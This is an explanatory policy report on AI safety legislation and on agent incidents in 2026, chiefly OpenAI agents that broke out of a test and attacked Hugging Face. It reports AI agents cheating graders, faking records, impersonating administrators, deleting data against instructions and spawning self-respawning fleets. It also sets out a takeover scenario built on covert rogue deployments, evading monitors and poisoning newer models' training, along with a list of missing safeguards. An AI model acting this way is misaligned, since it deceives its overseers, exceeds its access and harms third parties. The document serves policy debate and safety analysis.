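Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them publicly or internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as Hugging Face.

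The draft is also the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. The Commerce Department's AI centre could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limit the inputs to development, which could include computing power. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that the centre could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

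Even testing before internal deployment leaves a gap. OpenAI's agents got out during the test, before anyone had a result to base a decision on. In a case like that, the useful part of the draft is its on-site evaluators. An evaluator who understood the message board could have asked why the run was continuing, which OpenAI's own staff did not do when they looked into the alert in June.

Timing is a larger problem. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, which Sara Jacobs's office describes in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as limited to serious and immediate danger. Most of the other measures would start after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the draft in January 2027. Amodei's botnet warning of September 2026 covered at most the next 12 months, a period that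 would end about ten months before most of the law took effect. The delay should alarm anyone who shares that forecast, though someone who doubts it may think 18 months a sensible time to write standards that work.

#### Whether the regulator would be independent

All three bills give the Commerce Department broad discretion. The department already has a testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly CAISI). Its staff have recently been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This has raised doubts about the centre's independence. The bills' sponsors need to address the possibility that a president who wants to win a race with China might discourage the centre from blocking an American model, and that a president with a grudge against one company might encourage it to block that company's.

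On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups, from Consumer Reports to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sent Senate leaders a letter setting out minimum terms for a federal law. The groups wanted binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further, according to the letter, which was published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Trahan's revised bill lacks the binding standards. The SAFE draft comes closest to the full list, but it relies on the government's own evaluators, whereas the groups stressed independence.

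Federal proposals have changed quickly on whether to override state AI laws. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, none of the three Commerce Department bills would override stronger state laws.

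Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, with Blumenthal in September 2025, well before the incidents. The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up a compulsory testing programme for the most powerful systems, and companies that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The deadline is much shorter than the SAFE draft's, which matters if Congress wants tests to begin soon.

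### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published a far more restrictive bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get the department's approval before releasing it to the public.

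The pause would start when the law passed, with no incident needed, and last as long as it took to build a new department and write its rules. Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI systems, and pointed to possible medical breakthroughs. The department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but American companies would have to stop without waiting for one.

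Sanders's argument relies on the companies' own statements. The senator told reporters that letting them build more advanced products is irresponsible "if the leaders acknowledge they are losing control". But the leaders disagree about how soon control might fail, and warning that they could lose control is different from acknowledging that they are already losing it.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. This ban depends much less on forecasts, since some of these abilities already exist. An agent in AISI's July test invented several identities to deceive a volunteer maintainer, so on a literal reading the model it ran on already has one of these characteristics. If the ban covers any model able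 to deceive people, it could apply to many ordinary commercial systems, far more than the name suggests.

Steinhauser, who had praised the Kill Switch Act, credited Sanders and Casar with pushing Congress to act but called for "a more measured approach".

### What people inside the companies have asked for

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked only for the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", not for a slowdown. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

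They reason that society may need the option to buy time, but that no company or country wants to slow down while its rivals keep going. There is currently no accepted way to slow everyone at once. The statement names no trigger, agency or start date and leaves the design of the tools open. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that developers should begin designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

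A request like this is easy to support without much confidence in any timetable. Someone who puts the chance of runaway AI research in the next few years at 10% might still want tools available that could slow it. Using those tools would require a much stronger case, which the signatories left for later.

#### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic has gone further and drafted a bill, which it had been showing confidentially to members of Congress before Politico published details on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading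 its developer's controls.

Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. To block a model, the government would have to prove the imminent risk to a court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

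Anthropic defended the bill as a version of proposals it had advocated openly since June. Critics objected that it was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Hashim also feared that a weak law would use up Congress's willingness to act and prevent a stronger one. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on this because it was "not precise enough".

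The objection about the threshold is persuasive. Nobody has suggested that the Hugging Face attack came near $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties, so it would not have met the test, even though agents evaded their developer's controls. Officials would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen. Commerce faced no such test in June when it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's own models. A high bar protects companies from officials acting on a hunch, but requiring the harm to be "imminent" makes it least useful against a danger that develops unnoticed and then escalates quickly.

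#### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei proposed broader legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The earlier essay had proposed that companies give embedded evaluators employee-like access, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. Its decision to delay training its next model is another voluntary step toward these principles.

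These principles overlap heavily with the SAFE draft that appeared two days later. Both call for people inside the companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. However, Amodei does not support what Sanders and Casar want, and considers stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Amodei's plan is to slow down while seeking safety agreements with China and keeping export controls. The White House has taken a small diplomatic step by arranging a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

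The five principles would need much more detail to become a bill. A speed limit, for example, needs a way to measure speed, an official to check it, and a rule for what happens when a company exceeds the limit. The SAFE draft at least names the agency that would decide.

### How far each proposal depends on a forecast

One way to sort the proposals is by whether the case for them depends on expecting people to lose control of AI agents in the coming decades. A legislator who thinks agents are careless and sometimes dangerous, but expects people to keep control of them for decades, could easily vote for incident reporting, which would already have been useful in July. The same legislator would have little reason to vote for a ban on superintelligence. Several proposals combine both kinds of measures, so the table separates the parts where they differ.

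| Dependence on a forecast of near-term loss of control | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Barely any | Incident reporting (original FRONTIER Act, SAFE draft) | Companies report what has already happened |
| Little | Audits, testing and embedded evaluators (all three Commerce Department bills in varying forms, Amodei's first three principles) | These also catch security flaws and ways to misuse a model |
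| Little | AI Kill Switch Act | Officials act in an emergency, though companies must build the switch beforehand |
| Little to moderate | Approval before release (MONITOR Act) | Every advanced model must wait, but the check also covers misuse |
| Moderate | Anthropic's leaked bill | Officials must predict imminent disaster, but only from one identified model |
| Moderate | *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Tools for slowing down are worth having if there is a fair chance of needing them |
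| Heavy | Limits on the growth of capabilities (SAFE draft, Amodei's last two principles) | Companies give up progress now to avoid a danger that has not yet appeared |
| Entire | Ban on superintelligence (Sanders–Casar) | The law forbids a system that nobody has built because of what it might do |

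## The case that control could fail within months or years

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR who studies how people might lose control of advanced AI, was one of three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. On 28 August 2026, two days after the team published its report, she argued in a personal blog post that the attack was a large step towards an AI takeover. Her argument starts with agents that want to cheat on a test and ends with those agents, or later models working with them, running the company that built them. It does not require any agent to set out to rule people.

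The argument has six steps, and the evidence gets thinner towards the end:

| Step | What has happened | What remains a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Agents come to want a covert deployment | Agents gathered resources for shared schemes that lasted days | Agents try to set up a hidden deployment of their own |
| They can establish one | Agents took administrator control of an OpenAI cluster | Agents launch others that nobody knows about |
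| It escapes detection or survives removal | Agents faked some records and were hard to remove from Hugging Face | Agents hide from people for months |
| It draws in newer models | Agents on one model used material that agents on another had left behind | Agents recruit new models or tamper with their training |
| The company hands over so much work that the agents in effect run it | Companies are giving AI more of their research | Rogue agents gain control through that work |
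| They gain hard power | Nothing yet | Governments and armies depend on AI that rogue agents control |

### What Cotra predicted for six months ahead

Cotra's post predicted that within six months, by the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents would "likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment", in a passage quoted by Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. She meant a covert and persistent deployment inside an AI company. She did not predict that agents would have started one by then, or that they would have taken over.

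After readers asked questions, Cotra expanded the post on 30 August to explain how such a deployment might grow into a takeover, but she gave no date for the takeover. She told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, that agents might already be able to establish a rogue deployment. If not, she said, they quite likely would be able to within six months unless security improved dramatically. She also said that the difficulty depends on each company's security, which she lacks the expertise and access to judge fully.

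Cotra's most quoted line is that July's events felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing July with the reward hacks known six months earlier and asking how much further agents would have to go in numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, so the figure is not a probability. She thinks another jump of the same size could make agents try very hard to keep a covert deployment running. There is no unit for measuring such a distance, so the 50% figure is best read as the impression of someone who had studied the transcripts closely.

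Others in this camp put dates or odds on the catastrophe. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives 1 to 10 years as the period in which loss of control could cause a global catastrophe. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whom the OpenAI Foundation has appointed to its board, put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% within one year and near 50% within three years, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). The three-year figure assumes that AI companies fail to take proactive steps.

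### Why a test-taker might want a hidden deployment

Cotra's main evidence about motives is that the agents' schemes had become much more ambitious. A typical earlier reward hack, such as editing a test file, took minutes. In one of METR's evaluations, a model accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks, then spent a few hours trying to hack into METR to restore it. The July agents worked on their projects for about five days, and Cotra thinks many would have taken longer to finish.

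All this can seem far more elaborate than necessary for agents that were trying to get a high score on a test. Controlling a company, let alone a country, seems to be of little use for that.

Cotra replies that the methods used to cheat on a test can also be used to do much larger things. Each July agent had a fixed amount of computing and had to think about how to use it. A hidden deployment would have removed that limit. The agents could have launched other agents with no monitoring and no task except finding better ways to cheat. Cotra believes that if any agent had found an easy way to do this, it would probably have posted it to the message board and the group would have used it.

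AI researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that systems with very different goals can have the same reasons to gather resources, knowledge and freedom of action. Some evidence of this appeared in July, when agents worked hard to improve their internet access, often reasoning that it might help the group later, without a specific plan for using it.

Cotra expects a kind of evolution to follow. A rogue deployment set up to help with cheating would work better if it lasted longer, and the practices that helped it last would spread among its agents. Keeping itself going could eventually become its main activity. Nobody has observed this evolution, but it explains how a takeover could begin without any agent wanting one.

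The reply succeeds against the idea that a narrow goal makes an agent harmless, but it is incomplete. An individual agent has no further use for a hidden deployment once it has submitted its answer, so the argument holds only if agents will work for other agents' success.

Many of the July agents risked their own runs for experiments. One promised to do so, asked for two more hours on its task, and went through with the experiment after a coordinator wrote, "Please honor commit." But the agent that had thought up another series of experiments backed out when its turn came, because it saw more than a 10% risk of spoiling its run. Several volunteers also believed they were "poisoned", meaning that they had already seen a forged flag and would fail whatever they did, so they were giving up less than their language suggests. Patel suggests that training which rewarded agents for a shared result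 could explain the remaining sacrifices.

It is also strange that the agents tried so hard to do well on an evaluation, since the score does not feed back into training. Cotra attributes this to developers wanting models that keep trying after training ends. A model that worked hard only when it could be rewarded would be useless to customers, and its developer would retrain it. The drive to succeed therefore carries over into tests and ordinary use, and the habit of cheating can too.

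The problem does not seem confined to hacking exercises. In another case OpenAI reported, an agent was given a biology task but not a tool the task required, and it also broke out of its environment and cheated. Cotra concludes that the impossibility of the tasks mattered more than their subject, though she says researchers would have to rerun the July test with other impossible tasks to be sure.

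Cotra describes software as "wanting" things, which some readers object to. She defends this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the idea that it makes sense to describe a system in terms of goals when doing so helps predict its behaviour. People talk about what a corporation wants for the same reason. She adds that the agents' drives may still be as alien to people as an ant's.

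### Why the agents' cooperation worries Clark

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was most disturbed by how the agents worked together. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 471* that they formed a group by messaging one another, changed their goals as they went and accepted losses for the group's benefit. Clark thinks people have historically been very bad at all of this, and worries that AI systems are better at it and much faster. The incident made Clark considerably more worried that people would lose a conflict with machines.

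Clark's comparison with people goes too far, because armies and companies coordinate far more people for far longer. The point about speed is stronger, since the agents needed only four hours to develop their universal cheat.

Another reason to worry about cooperation is that the agents were so alike. Patel used to think that a conspiracy among AI agents would collapse as soon as one of them reported it, but none did. Patel now thinks that many copies of one model, given similar instructions, behave rather like one person. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises the same concern, that misalignment arising during a task could appear in many copies at once. If so, a developer gains little by having more copies of the same model monitor those already running.

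Patel sees this as a reason to want many independently built models, including open ones, since one of them might expose the others. Cotra values open models for research but doubts they could help control the most advanced systems, because the open models will be much less capable.

### Setting up a deployment and keeping it alive

METR was already assessing this risk before July, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected their robustness to increase substantially over the following months. Cotra works at METR, so her forecast builds on this assessment and should not count as independent support for it.

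Cotra believes the agents she studied, up to 13 July, lacked the permissions to launch new agents, but the ones that took over OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July may have had them. Patel went further, arguing in a post quoted by Platformer that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up a lasting deployment inside OpenAI, or even having copied out their own weights (the numbers that make up a model). Patel doubts they did, because the consequences would be obvious by now. OpenAI says it shut down everything running on the models involved, but nobody outside the company has published an investigation of that intrusion.

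The best evidence that agents can make themselves hard to remove comes from Hugging Face. Its technical report describes a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 machines, which would have survived if staff had only deleted the programs they found. The company had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters. However, the models directing the attack were running at OpenAI, and most of the agents stopped when something apparently ended their runs there. Their lasting access to another company's machines is a serious problem, but they had not set up anywhere to keep running after OpenAI switched them off.

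### Why the next failure may be harder to see

Cotra was most reassured by how little the agents thought about people in July. They worked hard to fool an automated scorer, but the agents that took over the research cluster were so conspicuous that OpenAI's security staff soon caught them.

Cotra thinks the agents probably set out to defeat an automated check only because the ExploitGym paper they had read described one. METR has people read transcripts for signs of cheating, and if the agents had learned that their own test worked that way, Cotra expects they would have put similar effort into fooling people. The same models work as chatbots that give advice about family relationships, so they know a good deal about how people think.

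The agents might have read the company's internal messages to see whether anyone had noticed them, limited their network traffic to avoid attention, or interfered with the tools that staff use to monitor computers. Cotra doubts that any of this is harder than what they did. One of their projects was to replace the programs they were supposed to break into with easier ones. The agents she studied never completed the swap, but OpenAI reports that the agents on 19 July did.

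She gives several reasons why a future failure might never become public. Agents may learn to pay more attention to people, for instance because developers include human judgement in their training. They may do their damage entirely inside one company, leaving no outside victim to report it. They may succeed in altering the records, which the July agents mostly failed to do. Future models may also stop reasoning in readable English, and investigators would then have to rely on another AI's account of what happened.

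Ordinary AI mistakes could also hide sabotage. Cotra's team relied on AI agents to read the July transcripts, and those agents were often sloppy. If a rogue deployment tampered with such reviewers to make them overlook the worst evidence, people might mistake the sabotage for the usual errors. This is why Cotra says the attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

The argument is plausible but hard to test. If the most dangerous deployments leave no visible trace, a year without visible incidents would be weak evidence against Cotra's view and no evidence for it.

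### From one company to hard power

A hidden deployment of a hundred or a thousand agents would not threaten a government by itself, but Cotra worries that, inside a company that trains a new model every few weeks, it could recruit each new model. The rogue agents could send the model instructions for joining them or, with deeper access, alter its training data so that it favoured the group. Because the new models would be more capable, they could hide and expand the deployment better than the agents that recruited them.

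Something faintly similar happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in a shared store and continued their work. But the later agents came across it while working on similar tasks, and nobody has reported agents deliberately recruiting a new model or poisoning its training.

Meanwhile, the company's staff would be giving AI more and more of their work because rivals were doing the same. With thousands of agents writing code, running experiments and summarising the results, a few unauthorised ones would be hard to spot. Eventually the rogue agents could control both the company's operations and the development of its next models without having to seize either openly.

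This part of the argument does not depend on one timetable. Cotra and Patel are both unsure when AI will start to take over AI research. Patel thinks it may not fully do so until the 2030s, but still finds the scenario very concerning. A rogue deployment could wait, and although Cotra concedes that a slower pace would give people more chances to find it, she doesn't think they would be certain to.

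The last step is the most speculative. Cotra expects governments and armies to come to depend on AI systems to plan operations and direct fleets of drones, because countries that refuse will fall behind. Whoever controlled the systems would then control military force. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) accepts that poorly controlled AI in military settings is a large and immediate danger, but thinks rogue AI is unlikely to overthrow governments by force. Even if Steckler is right, it would already be a disaster if agents secretly ran a leading AI company.

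### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Amodei was similarly alarmed in September, but for somewhat different reasons. In Cotra's scenario, agents become more ambitious and deceptive as well as more capable. Amodei worries that a botnet could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which would require only greater capability. He argues that a group of agents as misaligned as the July ones could cause a catastrophe if it were much better at hacking.

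That makes his warning easier to accept in one respect, because nobody has to guess how the agents' motives will develop. It also doesn't depend on a hidden deployment inside an AI company. But it assumes that developers will fail to fix, within a year, a problem they all now know about.

His other reason is recursive self-improvement, which he thinks has already begun and has drastically sped up AI progress since roughly the summer of 2026. Faster progress would also leave less time to catch a rogue deployment.

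Amodei wants every leading developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack in July had happened to it. He rejects the idea that the attack was one company's failure, since less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that "no lab has a robust solution", according to Platformer.

Amodei now favours slowing down, but he thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to make future AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that even one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

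Besides embedded evaluators, his September plan calls for common standards and limits on progress among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Both steps are meant to make it easier for a company to slow down when it fears its rivals will not.

### Krueger's case that rogue AI is already here

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the campaign group Evitable, made a more radical case in March, months before the Hugging Face attack. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) argued that three incidents in three weeks formed a pattern. An agent published an article attacking a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, while ignoring her instructions to stop. A Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

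Three cases are weak evidence of a pattern without some idea of how many agents were running. Yue also stopped her agent by cutting it off, so that loss of control was reversible. If "rogue" means breaking an explicit instruction, then rogue AI was certainly here in March, but that definition supports little beyond that claim.

Krueger's better argument is that tests can show an AI model is dangerous but cannot prove it safe. Developers grow a model through a process resembling trial and error, rather than programming it with unbreakable rules, and researchers do not understand how the result works. A model that passes its tests may therefore still behave badly in a situation nobody tried. Krueger doubts that any amount of investment will solve this in the foreseeable future. He calls for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by controlling or eliminating the specialised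 chips it needs.

The July attack fits this argument well, because OpenAI's agents went wrong in a combination of circumstances its staff had not imagined, including impossible tasks, a shared package store and a research paper that described the scoring. But engineers also rely on aircraft and bridges that haven't been tested in every situation, because they understand the physics and leave wide margins for error. The strength of Krueger's case depends on whether researchers can come to understand AI comparably well, and people who share his alarm disagree about that.

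### How much slowing down would be enough

Amodei wrote in November that the risks of AI can never be zero, but that with the right choices "we can make them very small." He opposes a pause, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers this far too optimistic. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, so making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so if the United States slowed down alone for that long, China would overtake it.

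Lifland and colleagues therefore want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed because China was set on racing ahead, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China. They share a version of Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but disagree with him about whether to try for a deal before carrying on.

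They have also estimated how much time Amodei's measures would buy. One is a waiting period during which a developer may not use a new, more capable model to improve future models. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. The group's median estimates are:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
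|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay to training its next model would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland stresses that the waiting-period estimates are highly uncertain. But they would have to be wrong by a wide margin for these measures alone to provide the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

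The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will pass before people can no longer stop the AI, which he calls optimistic. He also supposes that no progress happens during the waits between generations. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days.

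Häggström compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. To him, Amodei's September proposal had seemed like slowing to 50 km/h, but the 14-day wait looks more like 85, and he thinks the driver ought to stop. The analogy depends on the assumptions that there is a cliff nearby, which Amodei partly accepts, and that a driver cannot learn to see through the fog while moving, which Amodei denies.

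Amodei and Häggström also disagree about whether a company should wait if its competitors don't. According to Häggström, Amodei will not adopt the longer waits unless competitors do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the industry towards safer practices, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

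Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make far more powerful systems safe too. If even Anthropic's standards are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, then the benefit of encouraging others to match them does not justify also encouraging them to race.

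Cotra wants developers to remove training exercises that reward cheating, rather than add penalties that may teach models to hide it, and to let outsiders audit their training. She calls these measures a minimum and expects many of them to break down with superintelligent AI. By then, they would be useful for helping people recognise the failure in time to decide whether to pause.

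## The case that the incidents were engineering failures, not rogue AI

Cotra and Amodei study the July attack for signs of what more capable agents would do, while other critics ask why OpenAI let it happen. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, calls the rogue-AI story a distraction. She says OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She thinks talk of autonomous models benefits the company by shifting the blame and making its product look unstoppable.

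People who see the incidents as engineering failures disagree about how dangerous the agents are, but they agree that an investigation should start with the staff who set up the test and decided what the agents could access.

### Open gates and live tokens

Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, blames the design of the test. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Buckley says OpenAI measured success by whether the agents reached an objective, relaxed some security controls and underestimated how good the agents would be at finding an unexpected route. Buckley compares the agents to a dog told to fetch a ball while the garden gate is open. Nobody would say the dog had gone rogue if it went to the park down the road because the easiest ball to find was there.

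The writer Cal Newport is harsher. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, he blames OpenAI's "sloppiness" and cites a Financial Times report that the company had adopted more aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic. According to that report, OpenAI had received a warning that its approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", and its staff were unsurprised when one happened.

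Some of the other incidents fit this view even better. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's three break-ins began with a configuration error. Anthropic had told Claude that it was working in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the open internet. If an agent attacks a real server because its developer told it the server was simulated, it has done roughly what the developer asked. The earliest cases date from April, and Anthropic found them only in late July, when a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search its own records.

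In a similar case, one of Meta's models broke into an outside service after someone accidentally gave it internet access, according to *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem*, a Bloomberg editorial carried by Advisor Perspectives. The editorial calls the summer's incidents "human failures all around."

At PocketOS, the agent broke the written safety rules it had been given. But it had also found a token that could delete the live database, and the cloud platform did not require anyone to confirm the deletion. Someone at a company has to grant an agent its access, and Brinsa (2026) concludes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that instructions and access are separate layers of authority, and that access usually determines how much damage an agent can do.

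### The objection to the word "rogue"

The choice of words can shift responsibility from a company to its product. In The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility*, Robert Hart contrasts two descriptions of the July attack on Hugging Face, one in which OpenAI attacked after losing control of its own tools and another in which a succession of AI "civilizations" did. The second comes from Dwarkesh Patel's account. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar objects to Patel's description of agents as "giddy with excitement" and would prefer the dry style of a plane crash report.

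Glyn Moody's Techdirt article *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is good for headlines but hides important issues. Moody still takes the incidents seriously, and describes how OpenAI's agents impersonated an administrator of the German-language wiki by registering a nearly identical username, with a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e".

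Eryk Salvaggio takes the objection further in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, arguing that "1,200 agents" sounds like 1,200 independent systems when it was essentially one model run 1,200 times. Running a model 1,000 times gives it 1,000 chances to catch a mistake or repeat it. The correction is useful but not reassuring. Patel worries about the agents for much the same reason, since copies of one model are unlikely to report one another.

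#### Ferguson's position

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, rejects the language of rogue agents. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to Brinsa. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes him as saying that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, "I don't think we would say, 'Oh, what do we do about the tool?'"

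Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. This does not describe the July incident or the PocketOS deletion well, since agents broke their instructions in both.

But Ferguson doesn't need that claim to hold companies responsible. The argument that OpenAI should answer for its agents still holds if the agents didn't obey the company, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody ordered.

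### Which safeguards were missing

OpenAI's technical report is the best evidence for Khlaaf's claim that the attack was preventable. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some protections, but others were unintentionally missing or weak.

| Safeguard | State before the attack | What OpenAI says now |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking | Off, to measure full ability | They would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe |
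| Product instructions and tooling | Lighter test versions in use | The product versions can cut attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold |
| Auto-review, in which another model checks risky actions | Not in use | It would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | Aimed mainly at internal coding, not research tests | The current system would have alerted staff over a day before the breach |
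| Separate credentials | Many agents shared one until early July | OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads |
| Network isolation | No direct internet access, but a route through the package store | High-risk work gets two independent layers of isolation |
| Response to warnings | Staff saw signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July; tests resumed on 7 July | Staff should pause work if they cannot rule out a problem within 30 minutes |

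OpenAI says that if its "currently deployed" monitoring of reasoning had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI expanded that monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for, so the claim is not evidence that the company already had a working system and forgot to turn it on.

Hugging Face's servers first disclosed private files at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. If OpenAI counts that as the breach, its staff would have received the alert before 09:41 on 10 July, when an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials, and could have stopped the agents first.

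Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) gives a reason for doubt by questioning whether AI models can be relied on to monitor other models' reasoning, given the mistakes they made in analysing the July transcripts. But those AI reviewers had to explain what happened across very long transcripts, while a monitor only has to notice that something looks wrong. In July that would often have been easy, since OpenAI says the agents were "highly explicit" in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the automated graders. OpenAI's claim is plausible for those agents, but it may not hold for others that write down less of their reasoning.

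An alert also has to reach someone who acts on it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue. The new 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly than better detection does.

Haldar, a software engineer, thinks the missing protections were more basic than any of this. Haldar argues that agents should not be able to alter the record of their own actions, and that staff should monitor traffic entering and leaving a sandbox, as they would for any sensitive system. The point about traffic is hard to dispute. The weakness in the records may have been less serious than Haldar assumes, because OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors.

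"Perfectly prevented" is about right for the attack on Hugging Face but too strong for the escape. OpenAI blocked the flawed routes the agents had used before it resumed tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They then exploited more flaws in the store that nobody had known about. Basic practice can't patch an unknown flaw, though it can limit what an attacker can reach through it. But keeping the tests off after 5 July would have required no special insight into AI, and it would have stopped the agents from attacking Hugging Face on 11 July.

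The break-in to OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July was a more ordinary lapse. The agents escaped the package store's container through a recently published flaw in the machine's operating system, for which an exploit was already available.

### Perrow's normal accidents and the Morris worm

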